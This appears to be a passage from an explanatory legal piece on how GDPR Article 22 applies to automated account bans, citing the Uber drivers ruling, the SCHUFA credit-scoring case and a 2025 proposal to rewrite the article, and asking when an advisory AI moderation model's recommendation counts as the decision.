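Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can also apply to the original decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

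Whether a ban is significant enough depends on the account. The Dutch shop owner who lost five years of work on her Instagram profile has a stronger claim than someone who lost an account they never used. A platform could also argue that fast automated bans are necessary to perform its contract with users, but it would still owe them human intervention afterwards.

Courts have examined what counts as human involvement in a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding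 whether to lend.

Both rulings weaken the defence that a person approved the decision. If moderators nearly always follow a model's recommendation to ban, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. The owner of an AI reviewer that officially only advises could then have legal responsibilities it thought applied only to systems with write authority. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the recommendation was the decision, because the model may usually be right. The platform would need to show that its moderators had the time, information and authority to disagree, and that they sometimes did.

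In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The draft would turn the right into a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. It would also allow such a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Automated bans would then be easier to defend, since a platform could no longer lose on necessity just because it could have hired more moderators. The DSA's separate rule on appeals would still apply.
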